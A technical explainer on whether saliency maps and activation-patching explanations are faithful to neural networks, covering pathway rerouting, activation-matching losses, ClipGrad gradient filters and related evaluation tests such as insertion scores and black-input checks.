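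In a two-step insertion test, the network receives the highlighted region and then the full photograph. With the snow map, the probability of "dog" is 0.787 and then 0.665. Removing the snow unit lowers these to 0.333 and 0.212, so ρ is 0.38. With the map of the head, whose grey edge happens to excite the floppy-ear unit, the probability is 0.665 at both steps. Removing the snow unit changes only the second, to 0.212, so ρ is 0.66. The snow map is faithful, but its ρ stays above 0 because a classifier with three classes gives "dog" a probability of a third even without evidence. Every insertion test ends with the full photograph, which keeps ρ below 1 for the rerouted head map.

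The results on real networks are similar. Unconstrained EQO had a ρ of 0.793 on VGG16 and 0.822 on ResNet50, while every existing method with a competitive insertion score had a ρ between 0.36 and 0.46.

Removing any set of channels might lower the score, so Zhang and McMillan repeated the calculation on VGG16 with randomly chosen sets of the same size. With these random sets, ρ was about 0.995 for all methods, so the drop for the existing methods comes from which channels were removed, not how many.

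Zhang and McMillan also varied the layer and the stopping point on VGG16. Across three layers and three thresholds, ρ for Unconstrained EQO ranged from 0.726 to 0.916 and was far above every other method's in all nine combinations. But an existing method's ρ could vary widely with these settings. Grad-CAM's ranged from 0.246 to 0.607, mostly because a test that stops earlier removes fewer channels. A ρ of 0.6 therefore means little without the values of other methods under the same settings, and Zhang and McMillan set no pass mark. They describe their measures as a way to rank methods, not to certify them, because every step of an insertion test changes the inner activations to some extent, even for a good map.

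### How far the checks can be trusted

Training with an activation-matching objective should produce activations close to the clean ones, so a small distance between them isn't independent evidence that the objective made a map more faithful. On DeiT-Small, Zhang and McMillan's remedy constrains all the activations they measure. ρ is more independent because they choose the channels from the clean prediction alone, before looking at any map, and no version of their method trains on the result. ρ is still related to activation distance, because a map that keeps the activations near their clean values will probably also depend on the clean channels.

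The black-input test uses only the network's final answer, but it is less independent of activation matching than it seems, because its clean input is the black image itself. Training that kept the inner activations close to their values on a black image would leave the network little room to change its answer on that image, however it affected the network's answers on photographs.

These checks can also give conflicting results. One variant of the remedy stops activations from falling below their clean values but lets them rise. On VGG16, its ρ was 0.424, close to that of the existing methods, but it induced the requested class from a black image in 95.2% of trials, which a researcher using only ρ would have missed.

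Setting channels to zero could itself reroute the network's computation. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (2025) uses "hidden pathways" to mean units or directions that are inactive on natural inputs but become active, and affect behaviour, under an intervention. Zeroing channels in VGG16 could switch on such units in later layers. In ResNet50, only a single linear layer follows the removed channels, so there are no later inner units to switch on, and the high ρ is harder to dismiss on this ground. Zhang and McMillan tried replacing channels with their average value instead, but this could add feature-like signal and gave ratios above 1. They did not test replacing them with activations from another image.

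ρ can also be high without rerouting. The procedure stops once the probability has halved, so other channels that supported the clean prediction may remain. If a photograph contains two good pieces of evidence for "dog" and the set covers only one, a map that highlights the other will keep much of its score, although it relies on features that were active all along. The large activation distances make this an unlikely explanation for Unconstrained EQO as a whole, but it could matter for a single image.

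The version of ρ for transformers is weaker, and it masks image patches instead of channels. On 500 images with DeiT-Small, Unconstrained EQO scored 0.453 and the filtered version 0.397, but two existing methods, AttnLRP and SLOC, scored 0.467 and 0.462. One possible reason is that a patch represents a place in the image, not a feature, so removing the right place would hurt a mask that excites the wrong features there as much as it would hurt a faithful map. The main evidence against Unconstrained EQO on this network is therefore the black-input test and the activation distances, where its MSE was 0.260, compared with 0.175 to 0.193 for the existing methods.

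All of this evidence comes from classifying images with a single label, and from references that are plain colours or blurs. With these references, a mask can create new shapes along the boundary between the photograph and the reference. Zhang and McMillan acknowledge that the small adversarial shifts of Nieradzik and colleagues, or ROAD's imputed pixels, might limit rerouting, but they tested neither. A mask might still be able to exploit the adversarial shifts by choosing which ones to keep.

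### Rerouting in other kinds of explanation

Explanations that select neurons can have the same problem as maps of pixels. Khakzar, Baselizadeh and colleagues (2021), in *Neural Response Interpretation through the Lens of Critical Pathways*, studied explanations that keep the smallest set of neurons with which the network still gives its original response. Removing one neuron changes the input to the next layer and can activate neurons that were silent before. Khakzar and colleagues designed a pruning algorithm to exploit this on VGG16. Of the 10% of neurons that it kept, about 69% had been inactive on the original image. An existing method also kept neurons that had been inactive. They made up about 8% of the neurons it kept when its optimisation started from the intact network, and more when it started from random values.

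If training can also change the predictor, an explanation can carry the answer in a more obvious way. *Have We Learned to Explain?* (Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues, 2021) examines methods that train one network to select features and another to predict the label from them. One of these methods, L2X, reached 96% accuracy on handwritten digits when the selector revealed only one pixel. Since one pixel can't identify a digit, the selector had classified the image itself and encoded its answer in the pixel's position, and the predictor had learned the code. Jethani and colleagues prove that if the input fully determines the label and there are at least as many features as classes, the best solution to a common form of the training objective never needs more than one feature. A model retrained for a test such as ROAR could learn the same code. They propose judging the selection with a network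 trained on randomly masked inputs, which has had no chance to learn the code.

For language models, much of the debate concerns activation patching, in which researchers copy an inner activation from a run on one input into a run on another and record how the output changes. Distributed alignment search, or DAS, uses gradient descent to learn which direction in the activations to copy. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (Makelov, Lange and Nanda, 2023) gives a small example with three inner units, whose values for an input x are (x, 0, x). The output is twice the second unit plus the third, which equals x. The first unit has no effect on the output and the second is always zero, so the network computes the output through the third.

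Suppose we run the network on x = 1 and patch in from x = 3, copying only the value along the direction in which the first two units rise together. The units change from (1, 0, 1) to (2, 1, 1), and the output is 2 × 1 + 1 = 3. This is the output for x = 3, but it comes through the second unit, which no real input activates.

Makelov and colleagues found a similar case in GPT-2 small. Given an unfinished sentence in which Mary and John visit a shop and John then hands over some milk, the model names Mary as the recipient. They used DAS to find one direction in an inner layer that would make the model favour "John" instead. Patching along this direction removed 46.7% of the model's logit preference for the right name, while patching the whole layer increased that preference by 8%. They then split the direction into a part that the later computation does not use and the rest. Patching the unused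 part alone had no effect, and patching the rest alone removed only 13.5% of the preference.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024) object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that even intuitive and desirable explanations count as illusions under this definition, and that the cases found in practice are artefacts of how Makelov and colleagues trained and tested. The toy example supports part of the objection. Makelov and colleagues note that if we rotate the coordinates of the hidden layer, the "illusory" direction can play the role of the faithful one. Copying only the third unit also produces a state, (1, 0, 3), that no real input produces, so such a state is not enough to prove that an explanation is wrong.

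*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu, 2026) avoids part of this dispute by planting hidden pathways in pretrained language models, so that the right verdict is known in advance. The pathways are silent on every benchmark prompt. When DAS was trained with one kind of planted pathway present, 81% to 100% of its successes on a gender task came mainly through that pathway. This is strong evidence that optimisation will use such a pathway where one exists, but it does not show how common they are in unaltered models.

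Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, attribute much of the problem to the usual cross-entropy loss, which keeps rewarding a larger effect. Their reference is the effect of copying a whole inner state, which involves no learning. They prove that, to a first approximation, the effects of the state's orthogonal parts add up to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore exceed the whole only if the rest pushes the output back, as seems to happen in the GPT-2 layer. In one small model, Qwen2.5-0.5B, a single direction learned by DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as replacing the entire input did. When Tanyel and Ayvaz replaced cross-entropy with a squared error that targets the effect of the whole input, and changed nothing else, the excess just before the output largely disappeared across fourteen models.

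EQO's loss has the same feature, because it raises the logit without limit. A loss that aims at the clean output, such as a KL divergence, would not reward overshooting, but in the two-unit network it would still be zero for the activations (0, 1).

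## How is activation matching added as a loss term?

The most direct way to discourage pathway rerouting is to add the distance between the clean and perturbed activations to the loss. An earlier method, *MDM* (2022), trains masks so that the masked and original images produce the same activation at one selected position in the network. Suhail and colleagues match whole layers instead. Their autoencoder produces a mask m for an image x, which gives the explanation e = m × x. Training brings the frozen classifier's activations and outputs for e closer to those for x.

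A follow-up paper, *EXP-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2025), trains a new autoencoder from scratch for each image, which takes seconds. Each autoencoder produces only one mask and does not learn to explain images in general, so the method works on one image at a time, as EQO does.

### What each term prevents

The loss is a weighted sum of seven terms. In the formulas below, y is the class the classifier predicts for the full image, f gives the classifier's probabilities, φ_ℓ gives the activations of layer ℓ, d is a distance such as MSE, α_ℓ is the layer's weight, and r is a background of random noise.

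| Term | Formula | What training might produce without it |
|---|---|---|
| Activation matching | Σ_ℓ α_ℓ d(φ_ℓ(x), φ_ℓ(e)) | The same output through other inner features |
| KL divergence | KL(f(x) ‖ f(e)) | The right class, but distorted probabilities for the others |
| Cross-entropy | −ln f_y(e) | Similar probabilities, but a different top class |
| Area | Σ m | A mask that keeps the whole image |
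| Binarisation | Σ m(1 − m) | A mask that dims pixels instead of removing them |
| Total variation | Sum of differences between neighbouring mask values | Scattered specks |
| Robustness | −ln f_y(m × x + (1 − m) × r) | A mask that works only with a blank surround |

Because y is the classifier's own prediction and not the correct label, the method can explain mistakes. When ResNet-18 classified a wooden toilet seat as a paint brush, the mask kept the decorative print on the seat.

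A mask that keeps every pixel makes the activation and KL terms zero. When Suhail and colleagues trained EXP-CAM with the matching terms alone, the mask kept nearly the whole image. *Investigating and Simplifying Masking-based Saliency Methods for Model Interpretability* (2020) had already used area and total variation penalties to rule out such trivial masks.

The area term is the same for 100 pixels at 30% strength as for 30 pixels at full strength, and a classifier may still recognise a dimmed image. The binarisation term adds 0.21 for each dimmed pixel, 21 in total, and nothing for the full-strength pixels. Suhail and colleagues also round the mask to zeros and ones and use a straight-through gradient. That approach failed for Zhang and McMillan's nested masks but produces usable masks here.

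Total variation counts the pixel edges along the mask's boundary. A solid square of 4 by 4 pixels has a total variation of 16, while the same 16 pixels scattered across the image have 64. Without this term, Suhail and colleagues often got masks made of specks, which they considered harder to interpret. The term makes masks easier to read, but not necessarily more faithful. If a classifier responds to scattered texture, a smooth mask will misrepresent it.

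The KL and cross-entropy terms overlap, but a small KL divergence does not guarantee the same top class. If the clean probabilities are 0.46, 0.44 and 0.10, and the explanation swaps the first two, the KL divergence is only 0.0009 even though the top class has changed. The cross-entropy term pushes up the probability of the original class, which makes such a swap less likely.

The robustness term fills the area outside the mask with noise and trains for the original class, using only the model's output. The activation term compares the clean image with the blanked one, so the loss doesn't prevent the model from using different activations to predict the original class for the noisy image.

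Suhail and colleagues also promise a necessity constraint in their abstract, but none of the seven terms provides one. The robustness term tests whether the pixels in the mask are enough. A necessity term would have to lower the class probability when those pixels are missing, for example by penalising f_y on the image outside the mask. The difference shows in a photograph of several otters, where the method produced separate masks for different animals. Each mask was enough for the classifier to predict "otter", so no single one of these animals was necessary.

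### Layers, distances and layer weights

For ResNet-18, Suhail and colleagues use MSE to compare activations after the ReLU function at five layers. For EXP-CAM, they recommend MSE for convolutional layers and cosine similarity for linear ones. They do not report the layer weights α_ℓ, although these can determine which mask has the lowest loss.

Suppose a network has two layers with two units each, and the first layer's activations are much larger. Mask A changes the first layer slightly and leaves the second unchanged. Mask B changes the first layer even less but swaps the two activations in the second. The scaled MSE in the table divides each layer's MSE by that layer's average squared clean activation, which is the same as choosing α_ℓ to cancel the layer's scale. Cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

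| Input | Layer 1 | Layer 2 | Sum of MSE | Sum of scaled MSE | Sum of cosine distances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean image | (40, 30) | (0.5, 0.1) | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Mask A | (38, 30) | (0.5, 0.1) | 2.00 | 0.002 | 0.0003 |
| Mask B | (39, 30) | (0.1, 0.5) | 0.66 | 1.23 | 0.62 |

The unweighted sum favours mask B, even though mask B completely reverses the pattern in the second layer. The activations there are below 1, so reversing them adds less to the sum than a change of 2 in an activation of 40. Both scaled measures favour mask A.

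Real networks have the same problem, and the layer that dominates an unweighted sum differs between them. Zhang and McMillan measured the MSE for Grad-CAM maps at five layers of VGG16, averaged over the steps of the insertion test. From early to late, the values were 0.834, 3.729, 10.087, 3.100 and 0.755, so the middle layer would supply 55% of the sum and the last layer 4%. On ResNet50, the values at four layers were 0.021, 0.021, 0.011 and 0.505, so the last layer would supply about 90%.

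Cosine similarity avoids the problem of scale but ignores magnitude. If a mask reduced the second layer's activations from (0.5, 0.1) to (0.05, 0.01), the cosine distance would be zero, even though the next layer would receive activations a tenth as large. This matters most just before the output, where the logits depend directly on the size of the activations.

Choosing which layers to match means trading compact masks against control over the computation. A unit in an early layer responds to a small patch of the image, so blanking any patch that contains an edge will change some of those units. A mask that keeps 5% of the pixels therefore cannot match early layers closely. But constraining only late layers may be too weak. When Zhang and McMillan applied their gradient filter to layers 1 to 16 of VGG16, the maps had an insertion score of 0.525 and a final-block MSE of 0.559. When they applied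 it only to layers 16 to 30, the insertion score fell to 0.430 and the MSE rose to 0.717. They think that early deviations spread forward through the network. Their method filters gradients rather than adding a penalty, so a loss term might behave differently.

### What EXP-CAM and Med-CAM measured

The evidence for EXP-CAM is almost entirely visual. Suhail and colleagues applied it to five kinds of ImageNet classifier and to a small network for handwritten digits. They compared its masks with Grad-CAM on five images and with a transformer's attention maps on five more. For the digits, they compared them with abductive explanations, which use logical reasoning to find a smallest sufficient set of pixels. EXP-CAM's masks kept only 1–2% of the pixels in the digits. The masks look sharper than the alternatives, but Suhail and colleagues report no insertion or deletion scores, measured activation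 distances or averages over a dataset. They also used different loss weights for different images. In the comparison with Grad-CAM, the area weight ranged from 5.3 to 80, so whoever sets the weights has a lot of influence over what the mask shows.

They do report the classifier's confidence, which often rises when it receives only the explanation. In one photograph of a dog, it went from 0.26 to 0.53 with about 5% of the pixels. Suhail and colleagues attribute this to the removal of irrelevant background. But the loss itself also asks for higher confidence. The KL term is lowest when the probability equals its clean value p, while the cross-entropy term is lowest at 1. With weights λ_KL and λ_CE, their sum is lowest at

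p* = (λ_CE + λ_KL × p) / (λ_CE + λ_KL)

The published weights give the following values of p* for four of the images:

| Image | Probability on the full image | Probability on the explanation | p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zucchini | 0.59 | 0.89 | 0.90 |
| Granny Smith apples | 0.10 | 0.62 | 0.95 |
| Jackfruit | 0.62 | 0.92 | 0.96 |
| Window shade | 0.22 | 0.78 | 0.82 |

Higher confidence therefore shows that the optimisation worked, but it is not evidence of faithfulness. An explanation that reproduced the original decision on the zucchini would give a probability of 0.59.

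This also affects the main numerical result in the medical follow-up. *Med-CAM* (Suhail, Anand and Sethi, 2026) applies the same loss to breast tissue slides, skin lesions, retinal photographs and brain scans, with a different classifier for each. Average confidence rose from 85% to 96% on the tissue slides and from 75% to 93% on the skin lesions. The paper does not state how many images these averages cover or give the same figure for any other method. It compares Med-CAM with Grad-CAM only on the skin lesions, and only by eye. A classifier that is 75% confident about a lesion has found some evidence for other diagnoses, and a mask that raises the figure to 93% has probably removed some of that evidence. A doctor who relied on the mask would not see what had lowered the classifier's confidence.

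None of the three papers tests the loss without its activation term, so they do not show what matching adds. Formby, Wang and Smith (2026), in *Spatial Attention Noise Masking for Causally Sufficient Interpretability*, did run such a test. They train a mask generator together with a ResNet-18 classifier. One of their five equally weighted terms is the MSE between the classifier's final embeddings (the activations just before its output layer) for the masked and the full image. On CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, they removed one term at a time:

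| Loss | Insertion score | Accuracy on masked images |
|---|---|---|
| All five terms | 61.06% | 67.19% |
| Without embedding matching | 59.16% | 65.26% |
| Without the sparsity term | 27.35% | 74.92% |

Matching raised the insertion score by about two points and hardly changed the shape of the masks. Without the sparsity term, the masks turned uniformly white. Formby and colleagues report one figure per configuration, so part of the two-point gap could be variation between training runs. The classifier is also trained, so it can reduce the distance by changing how it processes the full image. The insertion score depends only on the output, so the result doesn't show whether matching prevented any rerouting.

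### Preserving one chosen target: SEAMS

Trędowicz, Struski and colleagues take a simpler approach in *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a method called SEAMS. It has two loss terms instead of seven:

L = ‖g(masked image) − g(x)‖² + 2 × α

Here g is any differentiable quantity inside the frozen network or at its output, and α is a budget that controls the size of the mask. The optimisation learns α along with the mask. To apply the budget, the method makes the mask's raw values positive, divides them by their average, multiplies them by α and clips the results to the range from 0 to 1. With raw values of 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 for four patches and α = 0.25, the mask is (0.75, 0.15, 0.075, 0.025). Raising the first value to 5 changes the mask to (0.83, 0.10, 0.05, 0.02), so a patch can gain weight only if others lose it. Most masks end up nearly binary without a separate loss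 term to encourage this.

SEAMS fills the removed area with a mixture of a blurred copy and a heavily distorted copy of the same image. It then randomly crops, rotates and recolours the result before each run, so that the mask has to work under many small changes. The target g(x) stays fixed at its value for the clean image. If the classifier gave "ice cream" a probability of 0.47 on the clean image, a masked image that produces 0.9 has a higher loss than one that produces 0.47. Unlike EXP-CAM's cross-entropy term, the SEAMS loss therefore doesn't reward extra confidence.

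SEAMS is activation matching at a single point if g is an inner representation. If g is a class probability, the method is purely output-based and does not prevent pathway rerouting. On the vision transformer ViT-B/16, Trędowicz and colleagues kept the top 10% of pixels and filled in the rest with ROAD's imputation. The average probability of the correct class was then 74.2% with SEAMS, compared with 56.4% with DAVE, the best of nine other methods. When they removed the top pixels first, three of the nine did better than SEAMS, as would be expected of a method that optimises only for sufficiency.

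Two checks by Trędowicz and colleagues make the sufficiency results less impressive. In a test on 100 images with a smaller transformer, ViT-S/16, SEAMS kept 58.8% of the class probability at the 10% level, but randomly scattered pixels kept 51.6%, because imputation can rebuild much of an image from an even sample. In the other check, on ten images, the average probability was 0.934 with a blurred background and 0.682 with a plain grey one. The blurred background still carried information from outside the masks, so the researchers describe the masks as sufficient together with the background fill.

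### Does matching every activation ask too much?

A layer's activations reflect the whole image, including parts that did not affect the decision. Suppose the snow classifier had a fifth unit that responds to trees, with a weight of zero to all three classes. In a photograph of a husky with trees behind it, a mask that keeps the dog and the snow but hides the trees leaves the logits unchanged, but the tree unit falls from 1 to 0 and adds 1/5 = 0.2 to the MSE. If this outweighs the penalty for the extra mask area, training will add the trees to the explanation even though they did not affect the decision.

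SEAMS allows a rough test of this objection, because the same procedure can preserve either the output or an inner representation. For ViT-S/16, Trędowicz and colleagues compared the class probability, the embedding from which the transformer makes its classification, and the separate representations of all the image patches, known as tokens:

| What the mask preserves | Average mask budget (10 images) | Insertion | Deletion |
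|---|---|---|---|
| Class probability | 0.017 | 0.822 | 0.257 |
| Embedding | 0.086 | 0.814 | 0.267 |
| Patch tokens | 0.063 | 0.789 | 0.284 |

Preserving the embedding took about five times the budget of preserving the class probability, with almost the same insertion and deletion scores. The tokens still had a cosine similarity of only 0.689 to their clean values, so matching them fully would probably take an even larger mask. The comparison is approximate because the budget penalty has the same weight for all three targets, although their errors are on different scales, and because the blurred fill supplies some of the background without using any of the budget.

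One photograph, of an ice-cream sundae with chocolate sauce, shows what the extra area can contain. The classifier gave it a probability of 0.47 for "ice cream" and 0.44 for "chocolate sauce". The mask for "ice cream" had a budget of 0.016 and covered the white scoop, while the mask for "chocolate sauce" had a budget of 0.014 and covered the brown drizzle. The mask for the embedding had a budget of 0.105 and covered both.

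Whether the drizzle belongs in an explanation of "ice cream" depends on what the explanation is for. The drizzle isn't needed to support that answer, but the classifier detected it and nearly chose the other class because of it. A KL divergence over all classes would also favour keeping the drizzle, since the explanation has to reproduce the 0.44. Some of what looks like irrelevant background in an activation-matching mask may therefore be evidence for a rival class. The objection does hold for units like the tree unit, which has no effect on any class.

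Suhail and colleagues' masks are very small, but they don't show that full matching is compatible with compact explanations. With about 95% of a photograph blanked out, many early activations must be far from their clean values, so the area penalty has probably overridden much of the matching.

A more selective approach is to match only the activations that influence the output. Zhang and McMillan propose weighting each unit's deviation by the size of its gradient under the insertion loss. The tree unit has a gradient of zero, so the loss would penalise losing the snow but not hiding the trees. However, the gradient is computed on the perturbed image, where a unit that mattered to the clean decision may be switched off. Its gradient can then be zero too, and the loss would not penalise a change that it should.

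## How can activation matching act on the gradient instead?

Zhang and McMillan work out how that relevance-weighted penalty would change the gradient and write the result into the backward pass as a rule, which they call ClipGrad, instead of adding the penalty to EQO's loss. At each layer where it applies, the rule sets some units' gradients to zero and passes the others on towards the mask. The classifier's weights and forward pass do not change.

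### From a combined loss to a filter

Write h for a unit's activation on the clean input, h̃ for its activation on the perturbed input, and γ for the gradient of the insertion loss with respect to h̃. If γ is positive, gradient descent pushes the activation down, and if γ is negative, it pushes the activation up. For the units i of a layer, the combined loss is

L = L_ins + β_int × Σ_i |γ_i| × |h̃_i − h_i|

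Here β_int is the balancing coefficient of the activation term. The distance is L1, the plain absolute difference, and |γ_i| is the relevance weight.

The weight depends on h̃, so an exact derivative would need second derivatives, as training through Grad-CAM does. Zhang and McMillan instead apply a stop-gradient to the weight, treating it as a constant when they compute gradients. This is almost exact for VGG16, whose layers only multiply, add and pick maxima, so γ stays the same until some unit switches on or off. It is a rougher approximation for a transformer, whose layers contain smooth functions.

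With the weight constant, only the distance needs differentiating. Its slope is +1 if the activation is above its clean value and −1 if it is below, so

total gradient = γ + β_int × |γ| × sign(h̃ − h)

There are four cases:

| Effect of the insertion loss alone | Current activation | Total gradient | At β_int = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises it (γ < 0) | Below clean value | (1 + β_int) × γ | 2γ |
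| Lowers it (γ > 0) | Above clean value | (1 + β_int) × γ | 2γ |
| Raises it (γ < 0) | Above clean value | (1 − β_int) × γ | 0 |
| Lowers it (γ > 0) | Below clean value | (1 − β_int) × γ | 0 |

At β_int = 1, every gradient is either doubled or cancelled. Zhang and McMillan fold the factor of 2 into the learning rate, which removes the coefficient. The resulting rule keeps γ if it would move the activation towards its clean value and otherwise sets it to zero. They call this version Value Matching (VM).

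Folding in the factor of 2 isn't quite exact. EQO's area penalty acts on the mask directly, so doubling the gradients that come through the activations would also give the image evidence more weight relative to that penalty. The rule simplifies the combined loss and does not minimise it exactly.

Suppose a unit has a clean activation of 1 and an activation of 1.5 on the perturbed image. Its total gradient depends on β_int and on γ:

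| β_int | γ = −0.4 | γ = 0.4 | γ = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.6 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.8 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.4 | 1.2 | 0 |

With γ = −0.4, the insertion loss pushes the activation further from its clean value. A β_int of 0.5 halves that push, a β_int of 1 stops it, and only a value above 1 pulls the activation back. With γ = 0.4, the insertion loss itself lowers the activation, so the activation falls at every setting.

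The last column shows the main difference from an added penalty. When γ is zero, the filter does nothing, but an MSE penalty with a weight of 1 would add a gradient of 2 × 0.5 = 1 on this unit, whatever the value of γ.

The filter also can't stop an activation from drifting when another unit moves the same pixel. Suppose an image has two bright pixels with mask values m₁ and m₂. Unit a equals m₁, unit b is an edge detector equal to ReLU(m₁ − m₂), and the logit is a + b. The full image gives a = 1 and b = 0. At m₁ = 0.5 and m₂ = 0, both units equal 0.5. VM blocks the gradient through b, which is above its clean value, but passes the gradient through a, which is below its clean value. A step of 0.1 therefore raises m₁ to 0.6, and b rises to 0.6 with it, so the artificial edge gets stronger even though the filter blocked its gradient. An added penalty on b would also raise m₂, and restoring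 that second pixel removes the edge.

An earlier version of the paper gives two reasons for preferring a filter to an added penalty. The penalty would need more computation and storage, and it would introduce new gradients that might interfere with the insertion objective. The storage argument is weak, since ClipGrad also has to keep the clean activations of every filtered layer for comparison. The new gradients do interfere, but they also let a penalty correct drift that the insertion loss ignores. No version of the paper tests an added penalty against the filter.

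### FGVis and the four variants

Wagner and colleagues had already filtered gradients in FGVis, the method behind their limousine experiment. They wanted a unit to respond to the explanation only if it also responded to the original image, so they required each activation to lie between zero and its value on the original image. They left the forward pass alone and, in the backward pass, used the gradient of a layer that clamps activations to this range. That gradient is zero whenever an activation is outside the range. They didn't add the layer itself because it would change the model they wanted to explain, and they rejected a penalty because it would add a hyperparameter to tune.

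FGVis therefore blocks a unit that has overshot in both directions, including the one that would bring it back. ClipGrad's rules depend on the direction of the push as well as on the activation. VM blocks any push away from the clean value, and Zhang and McMillan define three weaker variants:

- Inactivated Value Matching (IVM) blocks only pushes further above the clean value.
- Activated Value Matching (AVM) blocks only pushes further below it.
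- Inactivated Binary Matching (IBM) blocks only upward pushes on units that were inactive on the clean input.

The rules treat a single unit as follows:

| Clean activation | Perturbed activation | Push | FGVis | VM | IVM | AVM | IBM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | Up | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 1 | 0.5 | Down | Pass | Block | Pass | Block | Pass |
| 1 | 1.5 | Up | Block | Block | Block | Pass | Pass |
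| 1 | 1.5 | Down | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 0 | 0.5 | Up | Block | Block | Block | Pass | Block |
| 0 | 0.5 | Down | Block | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |

IBM follows from the same derivation if the distance depends only on whether a unit was active. Applied in full, that distance would block any increase in a unit that was silent on the clean input and any decrease in a unit that was active on it. Zhang and McMillan kept only the first restriction, because switching on a silent unit always adds a feature. They considered the second too strict, because a fall from 10 to 5 leaves the unit active and, in their view, seldom changes which features the network uses. Whether halving an activation is harmless depends on the layers above it, and it may well change a close decision.

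### What the variants do to the scores

On VGG16, EQO had an insertion score of 0.729 without a filter, 0.566 with IBM and 0.512 with VM, compared with 0.487 for the best existing method. The lead EQO gained by optimising the insertion score directly nearly disappears with VM and shrinks to about a third with IBM.

As expected, the filtered maps stay closer to the clean activations. In the final feature block, Zhang and McMillan measured:

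| Filter | MSE, VGG16 | Cosine similarity, VGG16 | MSE, ResNet50 | Cosine similarity, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.619 | 0.344 | 1.494 | 0.592 |
| VM | 0.545 | 0.688 | 0.412 | 0.758 |
| IVM | 0.567 | 0.656 | 0.435 | 0.743 |
| IBM | 0.629 | 0.658 | 0.415 | 0.757 |
| AVM | 0.952 | 0.628 | 0.399 | 0.766 |
| Best existing method | 0.573 | 0.640 | 0.491 | 0.709 |

VM's MSE on VGG16 (0.545) is only slightly better than that of Grad-CAM++ (0.573), the best existing method, even though Grad-CAM++ doesn't optimise anything.

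The filter's effect on the insertion score can change sign with the set-up. An earlier version of the paper reports these scores, averaged over 1,000 images:

| Method | Insertion, VGG16 | Deletion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet34 | Deletion, ResNet34 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nested masks, no filter | 0.511 | 0.194 | 0.546 | 0.272 |
| Nested masks, VM | 0.601 | 0.114 | 0.627 | 0.096 |
| Nested masks, IBM | 0.656 | 0.080 | 0.732 | 0.121 |
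| One mask, IBM | 0.458 | 0.075 | 0.649 | 0.136 |
| FGVis | 0.400 | 0.060 | 0.469 | 0.132 |

Here the unfiltered version scored worse than the filtered ones. Each optimisation step filled the hidden pixels with a new random colour, while the insertion test restored pixels onto a blurred copy of the photograph. A mask that creates shapes against one background may lose them against another, which would explain why rerouting didn't improve the score. Other settings differed too, so this is only a plausible explanation.

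The same table's comparison with FGVis helps separate the effect of ClipGrad's rule from that of the rest of the method. On VGG16, IBM with nested masks beat FGVis by 0.256 on insertion, but IBM with a single mask beat it by only 0.058, so most of the gap came from the nesting. On ResNet34, the single mask accounted for 0.180 of the 0.263 lead. FGVis had the best deletion score on VGG16. Wagner and colleagues had also reported strong deletion scores (0.064 on VGG16, against 0.098 for RISE), using masks optimised to delete the evidence for a class.

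### Why one variant fails on some networks

AVM differs from the other variants in the black-input test, which tries to "explain" every ImageNet class on a completely black image. In the 2025 version of the paper, VM, IVM and IBM induced the requested class in at most 0.2% of trials on every network. AVM induced it in 91.8% of trials on AlexNet and 94.1% on VGG16, but in only 0.1% on ResNet50 and GoogLeNet. FGVis had done about as well as VM, IVM and IBM in Wagner and colleagues' own black-image test, with rates of 0.0% or 0.1% on four networks.

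The failures follow from AVM's rule, which never blocks an increase in a unit's activation. Finding a limousine in a black image requires activating units that were inactive on the black image, so AVM allows it. It is unclear why ResNet50 and GoogLeNet resist these failures.

Zhang and McMillan attribute this to architecture. AlexNet and VGG16 are sequential, meaning each layer's output goes only to the next. If AVM blocks decreases in activation and allows increases, activations build up from layer to layer. In ResNet50, skip connections add a block's input to its output, so part of the signal bypasses the filtered layers and dilutes the build-up. Zhang and McMillan therefore recommend AVM only for networks with several branches, IBM or IVM for sequential networks, and VM as the default for all.

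This account doesn't fit GoogLeNet well, because GoogLeNet joins its parallel branches side by side and has no skip connections that add the input back in. Another possible explanation is batch normalisation, which rescales activations between layers. The usual PyTorch versions of ResNet50 and GoogLeNet have it, and AlexNet and plain VGG16 don't. Testing AVM on VGG16 with batch normalisation would help to tell the two explanations apart.

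Until then, neither the architecture nor an output score is a reliable way to judge whether AVM is safe. In the earlier version's tests on VGG16, AVM had a higher insertion score than VM (0.622 against 0.601).

### Filtering early or late layers

ClipGrad has no balancing coefficient, but someone still has to choose which layers to filter. The earlier comparison of VGG16's first and second halves belongs to a longer series with VM:

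| Filtered layers | Insertion | MSE, final block |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.729 | 3.619 |
| 1 to 4 | 0.550 | 0.610 |
| 1 to 8 | 0.544 | 0.584 |
| 1 to 16 | 0.525 | 0.559 |
| 16 to 30 | 0.430 | 0.717 |
| All (default) | 0.512 | 0.545 |

Filtering only the first four layers achieves about 98% of the MSE reduction that filtering all layers does, measured 25 layers later. Zhang and McMillan attribute this to early deviations spreading forward, but the backward pass probably contributes too. Gradients pass through the early layers last on their way to the mask, so a filter there acts on everything that arrives from later layers. If only late layers have a filter, the gradient can still pick up any pattern that the early layers respond to before it reaches the pixels.

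Filtering only layers 16 to 30 gave diffuse, noisy maps and the worst insertion score in the series, but the best deletion score (0.069, compared with 0.117 for the default). Choosing layers by deletion score alone would have selected this setting.

### The resemblance to Guided Backpropagation

A filter on the backward pass raises a suspicion of its own, because an older attribution method with a similar filter turned out to depend very little on the network it was supposed to explain. That method is Guided Backpropagation, introduced in *Striving for Simplicity* (2014). It changes how gradients pass through a ReLU. Let x be the ReLU's input and R the gradient of the class score at its output. As *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* (2020) sets out, the value that passes back is

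ordinary backpropagation: R if x > 0, otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation: max(0, R) if x > 0, otherwise 0

Guided Backpropagation discards every negative gradient, and *Striving for Simplicity* describes the result as an imputed version of the gradient, not the true one.

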